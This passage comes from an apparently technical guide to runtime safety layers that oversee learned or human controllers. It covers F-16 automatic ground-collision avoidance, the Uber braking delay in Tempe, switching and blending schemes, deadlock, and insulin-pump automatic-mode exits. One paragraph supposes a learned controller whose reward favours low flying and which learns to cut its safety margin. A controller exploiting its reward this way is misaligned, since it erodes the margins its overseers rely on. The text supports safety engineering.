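An automatic recovery need not allow for a person's reaction time, so it can start after the pilot's last chance to act. It still needs an extremely low false-alarm rate. Fabara reports plans to fit the system to about 640 aircraft. If each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use for older F-16s, the fleet would fly 192,000 hours a year. One needless recovery per 1,000 hours would mean 192 a year. The 34 accidents averaged fewer than three a year across the whole F-16 force, so needless recoveries would outnumber real rescues by more than 70 to one.

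### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers adopted three requirements, in strict order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Griffin and colleagues write that the system becomes inactive if an attempted rescue might endanger the aircraft or stop the pilot from carrying out the mission.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* gives the detailed requirements. To do no harm, the system must not make the aircraft depart from controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or endanger either. To avoid interfering, it must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in air combat and fly in close formation.

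The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source designs for other aircraft, gives two reasons for ranking collision prevention last in a collision-avoidance system. First, a system with a faulty reading of the aircraft's orientation could pull the aircraft into the ground, so it should switch itself off when it cannot verify that reading. Second, pilots will turn off a system that constantly interferes, and then they lose its protection. Needless recoveries are also a safety problem because they can distract or disorient a pilot.

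The order affects the hardware too. The part that flies the recovery has to meet flight-safety standards and run on redundant computers, while some other parts may run on ordinary ones. Griffin and colleagues describe integrity monitors that check the health of these parts and determine whether an automatic recovery would be safe.

### How pilots' own recoveries set the limit

To find out when an intervention would be a nuisance, the developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Burns said pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Her team designed the system to engage with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time left, which is too late for a pilot to recover unaided but early enough for the computer to recover the aircraft.

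The two figures come from an interview and may not use the same starting point, so the gap between them is approximate, but the method is still useful for any safety layer. The latest safe moment to take over depends on what the backup has been proved able to do. The earliest moment that avoids unnecessary takeovers depends on how close a good controller deliberately gets to the limit. The threshold should fall between these two moments. If there is no room between them, moving the threshold only trades unnecessary takeovers for danger, and engineers need a stronger backup, better sensing or a controller that stays further from the limit.

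A threshold in seconds also suits different dives better than one in feet. In the student pilot's dive, the F-16 reached 613 knots with its nose 55 degrees down, according to Fighter Sweep. At that speed and angle, an aircraft loses about 850 feet a second, or nearly 1,300 feet in 1.5 seconds. In a 5-degree descent at the same speed, it loses about 90 feet a second, or 135 feet in 1.5 seconds. A height threshold large enough for the steep dive would therefore interrupt ordinary low-level flying.

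### Triggering on the predicted escape

The F-16 system repeatedly calculates what would happen if it started a recovery at that moment. Griffin and colleagues describe the sequence:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path during a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
2. It uses satellite navigation to place the aircraft on a stored terrain map, then scans a fan-shaped area ahead. In a turn, the fan bends into the turn. In a steep dive, the scan covers an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction.
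3. It divides the scanned area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which reduces the terrain to a two-dimensional profile.
4. It lays the predicted recovery over the profile. If the two touch anywhere, the autopilot flies the recovery.

The system therefore doesn't engage during a steep dive as long as the roll and pull-up would still clear the ground. But because the terrain profile keeps only the highest point in each strip, a peak off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead, and the system may engage even when the aircraft would have passed beside the peak.

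Aircraft that climb less well need more than one escape path. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested designs that predict three or five escape paths for heavy aircraft. The layer waits until every path would hit the terrain within the set margin, then flies the one with the longest time to collision. The additional paths reduce nuisance engagements because the layer does not take over when a mountain blocks the climb straight ahead but a climbing turn is still clear.

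Trombetta tried both designs on a Learjet flying against simulated terrain and compared them with the best escape a slower program could calculate. He concluded that three paths were enough for an acceptable system if all three included a climb. He also recommended that the layer keep checking the terrain during the escape and control the angle of climb more precisely. If the aircraft doesn't follow the predicted escape, it can use up the margin that made it safe for the layer to take over late.

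### Flight tests and saves

Shapiro reports that AFRL's tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were a fair sample of later use, the true failure rate would probably be below about 0.2 per cent. Fabara reports more than 2,000 automated recoveries for a project that also tested a version the pilot could start by hand.

Fabara reports that after the tests, engineers adjusted the predicted path, the recovery, the height margins, and the pilot's controls and displays, both to protect against more collisions and to reduce unnecessary engagements. They had to make many small corrections because adding a margin to any of these parts makes the system engage earlier.

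The Air Force began fitting the system to operational F-16s in September 2014. According to a profile by Service to America Medals, a US awards programme for federal employees, pilots at first feared nuisance alerts and did not want to give up control. The first save, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds.

The highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, comes from *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. An earlier AFRL account lists 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020.

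Deciding what counts as a save can be difficult. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) describes three engagements on the F-22, another fighter, between 2016 and 2021. All three pilots landed safely. The Air Force's safety centre counted three saves, but Lockheed Martin considered only one definite. Nobody can replay the flight without the system, so nobody can be sure that an engagement that looks like a save was necessary. The count also omits needless recoveries and the missions they interrupted.

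The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with the system had no accidents of this kind in more than eight years, which is evidence that does not depend on classifying individual engagements. At the earlier rate, the whole F-16 force would have had about 20 in that time, although not every aircraft had the system and the size of the force may have changed.

Other operators are now adopting it. The US Navy will fit it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports. Lockheed Martin will supply a system of this kind for Israeli F-16s, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

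### What carries over to a learned controller

The F-16 system supervises a human pilot, and only part of its design suits a learned controller. The trigger transfers well because it depends on the aircraft, the terrain and the recovery, whoever is flying. The first version, in the mid-1980s, protected a research F-16 during tests of an automated attack system. Pairing such a system with an automated controller is relevant again. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA are testing F-16s modified to fly under AI control.

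The nuisance limit for pilots does not transfer to a learned controller. Pilots normally pull up with 1.5 seconds to spare because they value their lives and know that their reactions are slow. A learned controller may have no incentive to keep that margin. If its reward favours low flying, it may learn to pull up with half a second left, and the layer would then engage on many successful runs. Engineers need to measure the margin their controller leaves on successful runs, and measure it again after retraining.

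The order of requirements is the hardest part to transfer to a learned controller. Switching the layer off when its data are doubtful makes sense if a trained pilot is still flying. Fabara notes that the pilot can also stop a recovery at any time. If nobody has proved a learned controller's behaviour safe, switching the layer off removes the only verified protection. The layer should instead start a safe manoeuvre while its last reliable data still support one. "Do no harm" can stay first, but preventing a failure has to rank above avoiding interference, and engineers must find another way to reduce unnecessary takeovers.

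### The one-second pause in Tempe

An Uber test vehicle used a different rule to avoid false alarms. On the night of 18 March 2018, the vehicle, a Volvo XC90 under computer control, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report describes what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

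The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. It did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour.

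The software then delayed emergency braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, time to take over.

When the pause ended, a second rule let the software brake fully only if that would still prevent the collision. By then full braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

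Full braking 1.2 seconds before the impact would probably not have prevented the collision either, but it could have made it much less severe. The car was then about 22 metres from her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour if the brakes had responded instantly. Brakes take time to build up force, so the actual reduction would have been smaller.

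The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the computer was driving. Uber gave the board two reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so one might misread the other's signals. And Volvo's brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

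The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors, so the braking rules only partly explain the crash. Afterward, Uber removed the pause, let the software brake even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's braking system on.

The F-16 system also delays its intervention, but it keeps checking that a recovery would still succeed and engages before that stops being true. Uber's system paused for one second regardless of how much time was left. A layer can safely pause to confirm a hazard only if the proof includes the pause in the reaction time. At 43 miles per hour, a car covers about 19 metres in a second, so the layer would have to start checking 19 metres earlier. From farther away, it would probably detect more false hazards. It is usually better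 to reduce false alarms by improving the monitor, because every second of confirmation leaves the backup less room to act.

### Computing the best moment to switch

Designers can also treat the engagement rule as an optimisation problem. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) looked for a rule that never allows a failure and otherwise keeps the untrusted controller in charge for as long as possible.

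They first show flaws in two common rules. One is to predict the machine's path under the untrusted controller for a few seconds and switch to the backup if the path becomes unsafe. By the time the backup takes over, inertia may already have made the failure unavoidable. The F-16 system avoids this mistake by predicting the recovery instead.

The other rule switches to the backup before the machine leaves the states from which the backup can keep it safe. This rule is safe, but Miller and colleagues show that it can block the untrusted controller unnecessarily. In their example, the untrusted controller moves a machine from a safe state A to a state B and then back to A. The backup can hold the machine at A but would fail from B. The rule therefore never lets the untrusted controller act, even though that controller could run forever without failing.

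Their alternative trains a neural network to do the switching. The network earns a reward of up to r for each step, for example 1 point whenever the untrusted controller is in charge. In an unsafe state, it receives the penalty

−r / [γⁿ(1 − γ)]

where γ is the discount factor and n is the number of states. In the experiments, they replaced n with the maximum number of steps in a run. With r = 1, γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485 points. Discounting shrinks a penalty on the 400th step to about 200 points, which equals the most reward that the network could earn in an endless run. A failure at any time therefore costs at least as much as perfect performance could gain. Miller and colleagues prove that, if a safe rule exists, the best rule under this reward is also the best safe rule.

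One study compared a trained network with a method that calculates every state the machine might reach. Each result averages 100 simulations with random settings, and neither method had a failure.

| Scenario | Untrusted controller's share of time, trained switching | Untrusted controller's share of time, reachability method |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car at a safe distance | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
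| Following a turning vehicle past an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four aircraft following a leader | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The trained network increased the untrusted controller's share in three scenarios and reduced it in two. Miller and colleagues attribute the two reductions to training that found a safe rule but not the best one. In a separate test of the scenario with one following aircraft, the network took under 4 milliseconds per decision, compared with nearly 200 for the reachability method.

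The theorem makes the safety evidence look stronger than it is. The proof covers the exact best rule, which the network is not guaranteed to find in training. A hundred runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent. Some of the extra time may come from relying on the untrusted controller to escape states like B, where the backup cannot help. If that controller changes after retraining or meets unfamiliar conditions, the switching rule may no longer be safe.

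The proof still holds if the network can engage the backup earlier than the verified limit but never later. This gives up any gain that depends on trusting the unverified controller. Engineers can give the controller more time before the backup takes over, without trusting it, by improving the backup or checking more switching times, as the gatekeeper design did in the corridor simulation.

A larger share of control time does not necessarily mean better performance either. Miller and colleagues also trained the network with a reward for keeping the following vehicle in the right zone behind its leader. In the car-following scenario, the untrusted controller's share fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent, but the average distance to the leader hardly changed, from 12.3 to 11.6. The backup was evidently good enough to do most of the driving in this task. Engineers should therefore optimise the result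 they want and use the controller's share of time only to help explain it.

### Tuning the threshold to the dive

More recent work optimises the timing while keeping an explicit safety formula. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) defines a recovery as nuisance-free if the aircraft's lowest clearance above the terrain exactly equals a chosen safety margin and at least one control command stays at its permitted maximum until that lowest point. A recovery that starts too early leaves extra height, and one that is too gentle may seem unnecessary to a pilot who could have pulled up harder.

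A simplified version of their barrier function shows why one fixed setting cannot suit every dive. Suppose an aircraft is h metres above its safety margin and descending at w metres per second. The layer requires an upward acceleration of at least

2kw − k²h

where k sets how late the layer may act. In a steady descent, the layer first intervenes at a height of 2w/k, and the strongest pull it later demands is about 0.37kw. A larger k therefore delays the intervention but requires a harder pull.

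A value of k chosen for the fastest dive makes the layer intervene twice as high as it needs to in a dive at half the speed. If the aircraft can achieve a net upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, roughly a 5 g pull-up less gravity, k can be at most about 0.54 in a descent at 200 metres per second. With that k, the layer intervenes 740 metres above the margin in that descent, and 370 metres above it in a descent at 100 metres per second. The aircraft could safely use twice the value of k in the slower descent, and the layer could then wait until 180 metres.

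Altunkaya and Özkol adapt their barrier function to the aircraft's pitch angle, bank angle and airspeed, using settings they optimise before the flight. The layer needs only the current state, so it does not have to predict a whole recovery in every cycle. A separate filter keeps the layer's commands within the aircraft's limits, including the angle of attack at which the aircraft would stall.

In a detailed F-16 simulation, the layer prevented a crash in 849 of 850 random dives, and the researchers report no nuisance engagements. In the dive that crashed, at least one assumption behind the safety formula did not hold. A designer would need to find out whether the aircraft was already beyond recovery at the start or the optimised timing left too little room, because the layer should engage earlier only in the second case.

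## Choose how the layer intervenes and returns control

The engagement threshold determines when the layer takes over. Engineers must still choose which command the layer sends to the machine and when the learned controller regains control. Depending on these choices, a robot may drive around an obstacle or stay stopped in front of it permanently, even if the safety proof is equally sound in both cases.

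### Switching, projection and blending

The original Simplex architecture used switching. In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the layer predicts where the machine will be one cycle later if it carries out the proposed action a:

output = a if the predicted state is inside the envelope, and b otherwise

Here b is the backup controller's command.

Projection looks for the permitted command nearest to the proposal:

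output = the command u that minimises ‖u − a‖², among all u that meet the safety condition

The double bars denote the distance between two commands. The safety condition is usually the barrier inequality, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the safe set.

Blending mixes the two commands:

output = (1 − λ) · a + λ · b

The weight λ is 0 well inside the envelope and rises to 1 at the edge. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) treats switching as the special case in which the weights are only ever 0 or 1, and warns that such sudden changes may not suit devices like pacemakers. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* calculates the weight as

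λ = [exp(p(1 − m)) − 1] / [exp(p) − 1]

where m is the safety margin, scaled to run from 1 in clearly safe states to 0 at the edge. A larger p delays the blending until the machine is closer to the edge. A small neural network sets p, and it trains together with the controller.

The wall example shows how the three differ. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second and the controller proposes to hold that speed. The backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so with no reaction delay the edge of the envelope is 8 metres from the wall. The projection uses α = 1 per second, and the blending uses p = 5 and a margin that falls from 1 at 18 metres to 0 at 8 metres.

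| Intervention | Braking 10 m from the wall | Braking 8 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Switching | None | 4 m/s² |
| Projection | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| Blending | About 1.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² |

All three brake fully at the edge. Switching intervenes latest and most abruptly, while the other two slow down somewhat earlier to keep the motion smoother.

Blending needs an extra safeguard because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the controller steers left around a pillar and the backup steers right, an even mixture drives straight into it. *Safe Online Learning* notes that a mixture of two commands always stays within the motors' usual limits, but that does not make it safe. The design therefore sets λ to 1 as soon as the monitor detects an imminent violation, and its safety depends on that trigger and on the backup.

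### Chattering

Chattering happens when control alternates rapidly between the learned controller and the layer. Suppose a drone's controller keeps steering towards a point just beyond a permitted boundary. The layer pushes the drone back, then lets the controller's next proposed action through because it is safe. The drone returns to the boundary and the cycle repeats.

Hobbs and colleagues list the practical effects of chattering, including worn actuators, interruptions to other equipment and uncomfortable passengers. Chattering can also undermine the safety proof. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that engineers may never have measured how the machine responds to such rapid changes of command. The real machine may then differ from the model by more than the proof allows.

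Hobbs and colleagues recommend projection, which picks the safe command nearest to the proposed one, as a cure for chattering because its output varies smoothly with the state and the proposal. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found strong chattering in a drone's safety layer that picks commands in the same way. The layer plans a safe path several steps ahead but minimises only the correction in the coming step, so it may let the drone fly very close to the boundary and then correct it sharply.

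An obvious remedy is to penalise every change of command. That would smooth the motion, but it would also interfere with fast manoeuvres that are perfectly safe. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues instead minimise the corrections over the next M steps:

total correction = Σ w(j) · ‖aⱼ − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

Here aⱼ is the command that the learned controller would probably propose j steps from now, uⱼ is the command in the layer's plan for that step, and w(j) is the weight on that step. The layer predicts the proposals by running the controller on the layer's model of the machine. With M = 1, the formula is the ordinary one-step filter.

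In tests with the one-step filter, a palm-sized Crazyflie drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimetres on average near the boundary. Looking 10 steps ahead reduced this to 3.6 centimetres. The safety guarantee still holds because the new formula changes only which safe plan the layer chooses. Wrongly predicting the controller's actions can therefore make the flight less smooth but not unsafe, provided that the model's errors stay within the limit the proof assumes.

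### Deadlock behind an obstacle

A deadlock reduces capability more than chattering does, because the machine stops making progress altogether. Suppose a robot can move in any direction at 1 metre per second. A round pillar with a radius of 1 metre stands directly between the robot and its goal, which is 3 metres beyond the pillar's centre. The controller's proposed motion is always straight toward the goal at full speed.

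A projection layer limits the robot's speed towards the pillar to α times its distance from the surface. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 0.5 metres per second when it is 50 centimetres away, and at 0.1 when it is 10 centimetres away. If the controller proposes "forward at 1 metre per second" at 10 centimetres, the nearest permitted command is "forward at 0.1", which differs from the proposal by 0.9. Adding a sideways speed of 0.5 would get the robot round the pillar, but that command differs from the proposal by about 1.03, so the layer does not select it. Each correction is the smallest possible and keeps the robot safe, but the robot approaches the pillar ever more slowly and never gets past it to complete its task.

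A robot slightly to one side of the line does escape, because its proposal has a small sideways component that the layer does not remove. If it reaches the surface 1 centimetre off the line, it takes about 6 seconds to slide an eighth of the way round the pillar, compared with 0.8 seconds at full speed.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a filter that makes the smallest correction, every unwanted resting point lies on the edge of the safe set, where the correction exactly cancels the proposed motion. Changing α or choosing another barrier formula for the same safe set does not remove these points, so a robot allowed to approach faster will still get stuck in the same place, only sooner.

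They also show that, for motion in a plane, a bounded obstacle produces an odd number of these points, so there is always at least one. If there is exactly one, it is a saddle point, which the robot leaves after almost any small disturbance. If there are three, two are saddle points and the other attracts the robot from every direction nearby. In one of their examples, an indented obstacle traps the robot whichever stabilising controller the designer chooses, so the designer has to change the layer or the route.

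A robot can get stuck behind even a round obstacle. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, simulated a robot whose goal lay 3 units from the centre of an obstacle with a radius of 1.5. The controller corrected sideways errors six times as strongly as forward errors. Robots that started on the opposite side of the obstacle from the goal got stuck there, including one that started well away from the line through the obstacle's centre to the goal. Each time a robot began to slide round the obstacle, the controller pulled it back towards that line. By the paper's stability condition, robots can get stuck in this example whenever the sideways correction is more than three times as strong as the forward one.

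### How often robots get stuck, and what helps

*Control Barrier Functions with Audio Risk Awareness for Robot Safe Navigation* (Mootz and Akhavian, 2026) measured the loss of capability in a simulated construction site. Without a filter, the robot reached its target in all 30 trials but drove through obstacles on the way. A filter that drew a circle around each obstacle prevented every violation of the safety limits, but the robot then reached the target in only 12 trials.

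They then stretched each circle into an ellipse pointing towards the target. The robot reached the target in 23 of 30 trials, again with no violations. The ellipses forbid more space than the circles, so a builder who compared the two layers only by how much space they allow would have chosen the circles, which gave the robot less capability. The ellipses work better because they leave the robot room to move sideways along the obstacle.

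A safety layer that can slow a robot but does not change its steering may also leave it stuck. *BubbleCBF* (2026) reports simulations in which a wheeled robot with a conventional filter of this kind deadlocked in 19, 13 and 2 per cent of runs at three speed settings, each tested from 100 starting positions. The robot stopped if it was pointing at an obstacle and the controller did not turn it away. The paper's own filter, which builds the safe region from a cover of bubbles, completed all six real-world trials without a collision or deadlock, but six trials are too few to establish a low deadlock rate.

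Some remedies change the controller's pull near an obstacle. Reis and colleagues rotate it so that it never lines up with the direction away from the obstacle's surface. They prove that this removes every stuck point on the edge of a convex obstacle, given enough control over the machine's motion. In their simulations, the machine then reached the goal from the same starting points. For a similar design, *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) shows how to choose a setting that removes the stuck points or confines them to a small area around the goal.

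Other designs wait for a deadlock and then break it. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), simulated vehicles deadlocked with every barrier method tested. An added rule made two vehicles turn away from each other for one second if they had kept similar headings for the previous second. The turning commands still passed through the safety filter, so escaping the deadlock did not require relaxing the safety condition. *FORMULA* (2026), which controls teams of robots, declares a deadlock when safety penalties dominate and a robot is barely moving. It then shifts the path the robot is trying to follow, without changing the low-level commands.

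None of these remedies finds the best route around an obstacle. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) calls deadlocks "inevitable" for a filter that considers only the robot's immediate surroundings, and recommends pairing it with a planner that has the whole map. A learned controller can replace that planner if it has learned to choose routes, but if it has learned only to head for the goal, the layer also needs a planner or a deadlock rule.

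### Small corrections that become large ones

A machine can also reach its goal but perform worse because the layer corrects it too late. Suppose a drone must move 1 metre sideways to clear a pillar. It needs a sideways speed of 0.25 metres per second if it starts 4 seconds before reaching the pillar, but 1 metre per second if it starts 1 second before. A layer that makes the smallest correction at each instant does nothing while the drone is far away, because the proposed command is still safe, and then has to make a correction four times as large.

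The filter by Autenrieb and colleagues, which roughly halved the correction in simulated drone flights, gets its estimate of later corrections from a neural network. For a drone in state x, the network gives a cost-to-go, W(x), which is the total squared correction still to come. For each possible command u, the filter calculates

r = W(next state) − W(current state) + ‖u − a‖²

With a perfect estimate, r is 0 for the best command and positive for any other, and its size is the extra correction that the command will cause in the long run. The filter then minimises

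½ · ‖u − a‖² + ½ · c · (the amount by which r exceeds a tolerance)²

where c sets how much future corrections count. The barrier condition remains compulsory, so an error in the network cannot make the drone unsafe as long as the model of the drone is right.

On the first step of the flight described earlier, r would have been 2.04 without a correction. The early correction had a cost of 0.72, lowered the estimated cost of later corrections by 0.70 and brought r close to zero. The drone's smallest clearance from an obstacle during the flight rose from 6 to 22 centimetres.

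The learned filter reduced the correction at all 100 starting points, by an average of 49.5 per cent. Two more networks, trained from different random starting values, gave reductions of 49.2 and 50.6 per cent. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead in every cycle achieved 58.2 per cent, but took an average of 25 milliseconds per decision, compared with 3.3 for the learned filter and 0.3 for the conventional one. All three fit within the simulation's 150-millisecond cycle, so a builder with that much time could choose the planning filter. The learned filter suits machines with shorter control cycles or slower computers.

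Nothing guarantees an improvement in advance. Autenrieb and colleagues prove a limit on the total correction, but the limit includes every amount by which r exceeded the tolerance, and these are known only after the flight. A check after the flights confirmed an improvement in 299 of the 300 combinations of network and starting point. However, the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing. The network also learned the costs for one fixed controller, so engineers who retrain the controller will probably have to retrain the network too.

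### How blending compares with switching

*Safe Online Learning* compared switching and blending on four simulated tasks, with the same kind of monitor and backup. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives averages over five training runs, and higher scores are better.

| Task | Score, switching | Violations, switching | Score, blending | Violations, blending |
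|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

With the pole, blending scored within a point of an unfiltered controller, which scored 478.6 but broke the safety limits 74 times on average. Blending's largest gain over switching was on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, the difference between the two was much smaller than the variation between runs, and on blood glucose, switching did slightly better. A builder with a simple, slow process may therefore gain nothing from blending.

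Each controller learned its task behind its own layer, so the scores reflect both how well the machine runs with that kind of intervention and how well a controller learns behind it. A valid proof would have ruled out the switching layer's violations on the quadrotor, so the layer's assumptions cannot have held exactly there. Blending had no violations in testing, but it is the same kind of design, and the test results do not prove that it is safe.

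### When to return control

The layer needs a rule for ending an intervention. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched layers, which return control as soon as the takeover condition no longer applies, from latched layers, which wait for a separate release condition. That condition may be a fixed time passing, the machine reaching a particular state, or a person's decision. The F-16's collision-avoidance system is latched. It must hold its recovery until the aircraft will clear the terrain, and then end it immediately.

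An unlatched layer invites chattering, since the machine is still at the edge of the envelope when the controller gets it back. A separate, stricter threshold for returning control prevents this. Engineers call the gap between the two thresholds hysteresis, and an ordinary thermostat uses it to avoid turning the heating on and off every few seconds. Jäger and colleagues use it on their delivery robot. They measure the robot's deviation with a quantity V that grows with the square of the error, and return control only when

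V ≤ ρ · c

where c is the value of V at the edge of the safe region and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, the error must shrink to about 71 per cent of its value at the edge. With ρ = 0.01, it must shrink to 10 per cent.

A strict threshold keeps the backup in control for longer. Suppose the backup reduces the error by 63 per cent every 2 seconds. An intervention that starts at the edge then lasts 0.7 seconds with ρ = 0.5 and 4.6 seconds with ρ = 0.01. At six interventions a minute, the backup would be in control for about 4 seconds of each minute with ρ = 0.5 and 28 seconds with ρ = 0.01. A stricter threshold may also make interventions less frequent, so engineers have to measure the total time the backup is in control as well as the length of each intervention.

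Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, base both rules on a barrier function h, which is positive in states from which the backup can keep the system safe. Their application is a small local electricity grid with a neural network controlling the voltage. The backup takes over if

predicted h after one cycle − largest prediction error ≤ 0

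or if the state is close to the limits within which the prediction is valid. The network gets control back when

h ≥ m · T · |rate of change of h|

where T is the length of a cycle and m is the number of cycles for which the backup should probably not be needed again. If h is changing by 2 per second, T is 0.1 seconds and m is 5, then h must be at least 1. The state must also be far enough from its limits to stay within them for m cycles.

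Damare and colleagues chose the return rule by judgement because it does not affect safety. Even if the network gets control back too early, the takeover rule checks its next command. Engineers can therefore tune the return rule for performance without repeating the proof. A more cautious version uses the fastest possible change in h to guarantee m cycles without another takeover, but Damare and colleagues warn that it may leave the backup in control for longer than desired.

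However, alternating between controllers can cause instability even if each is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time, called the dwell time, so that the machine settles before the next switch. A dwell time also limits how often chattering can occur, but one that is too long has the same drawback as an overly strict threshold.

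The learned controller loses the most capability when the layer never returns control. If the layer intervenes once an hour on average and holds control for 3 seconds each time, the learned controller loses about 24 seconds of an eight-hour shift. If the first intervention is permanent, the learned controller runs for about one hour on average and the backup runs for the other seven. That may be right if the intervention revealed a fault, and Hobbs and colleagues mention systems that stay latched until a human operator supervises a reset. But if the controller only came close to the edge of the safe region, a permanent takeover loses most of the capability the layer was meant to protect.

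### Automatic mode in insulin pumps

Insulin pumps provide clinical evidence on what happens when an automatic system often gives up control. A sensor measures the user's glucose and the pump adjusts the insulin. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains that these systems are "hybrid" because the user must still program meal doses. The first on the market was Medtronic's MiniMed 670G.

The pumps are only an analogy for a learned controller, because both the 670G and its successor, the 780G, use conventional adaptive control. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes the 670G's algorithm as proportional-integral-derivative control, which responds to the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. When the automatic mode ends, a person takes over as the backup.

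The automatic mode, which Medtronic calls Auto Mode, is worth keeping on. In the trial that led to the 670G's approval, the share of time that glucose spent in the target range rose by 5.0 percentage points in adults and 6.8 in adolescents, or between one and two hours a day. But according to *Current Diabetes Technology*, users had to calibrate the sensor with a finger-prick test every 12 hours and whenever the pump displayed a prompt.

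Two studies followed children on hybrid pumps with an Auto Mode of this kind. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, the pumps left automatic mode an average of 5.1 times a week over three months. The rate fell from 8.4 times a week in the first two weeks to 4.2 in the third month, after the children and their families gained experience.

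*Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found the opposite trend in children's use of the mode. Among the children it followed, the share of time in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent after four weeks to 69 per cent at three months and 63 per cent at six months, when the pumps were out of automatic mode for about 62 hours a week. Of the 71 children who started, ten (14 per cent) stopped using the mode, six of them within six months. These figures do not show how many stopped because of the exits.

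Exits were much rarer with the newer system. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 users, whose pumps left automatic mode 0.9 times a week and spent 94.1 per cent of the time in it. The pump triggered 0.4 exits a week and the user 0.5. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, a study of 28 children and adolescents, the 780G was in automatic mode 99.8 per cent of the time two days after they switched it on.

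*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports 1.2 exits a week in a trial of the same type of system. The most common reasons were that users turned the mode off (0.3 times a week), nobody had calibrated the sensor (0.3) or the sensor had expired (0.2). In the last two cases, the pump first fell back to a "Safe Basal" setting and ended the mode when that setting reached its time limit. Most of these pump-triggered exits came from missing sensor information, so a longer-lasting sensor or one that needs no calibration could prevent them without changing the dosing algorithm.

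The drop from about five exits a week to about one cannot be attributed to better exit rules alone. Medtronic also changed the dosing algorithm, and a better algorithm keeps glucose away from the levels at which a pump would exit automated control. The higher figure also comes from children who were moving from injections to a pump, while the large 780G study covers a much broader group. To isolate the effect of the exit rules, researchers would have to test one algorithm with each set of rules in comparable users.

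## Train the controller with the layer in place

A controller can learn to work with a finished safety layer if every action it proposes in training passes through that layer. Engineers must then decide what the learning algorithm should record when the layer changes an action, and whether it matters if the controller comes to rely on the layer.

### What the learning algorithm records

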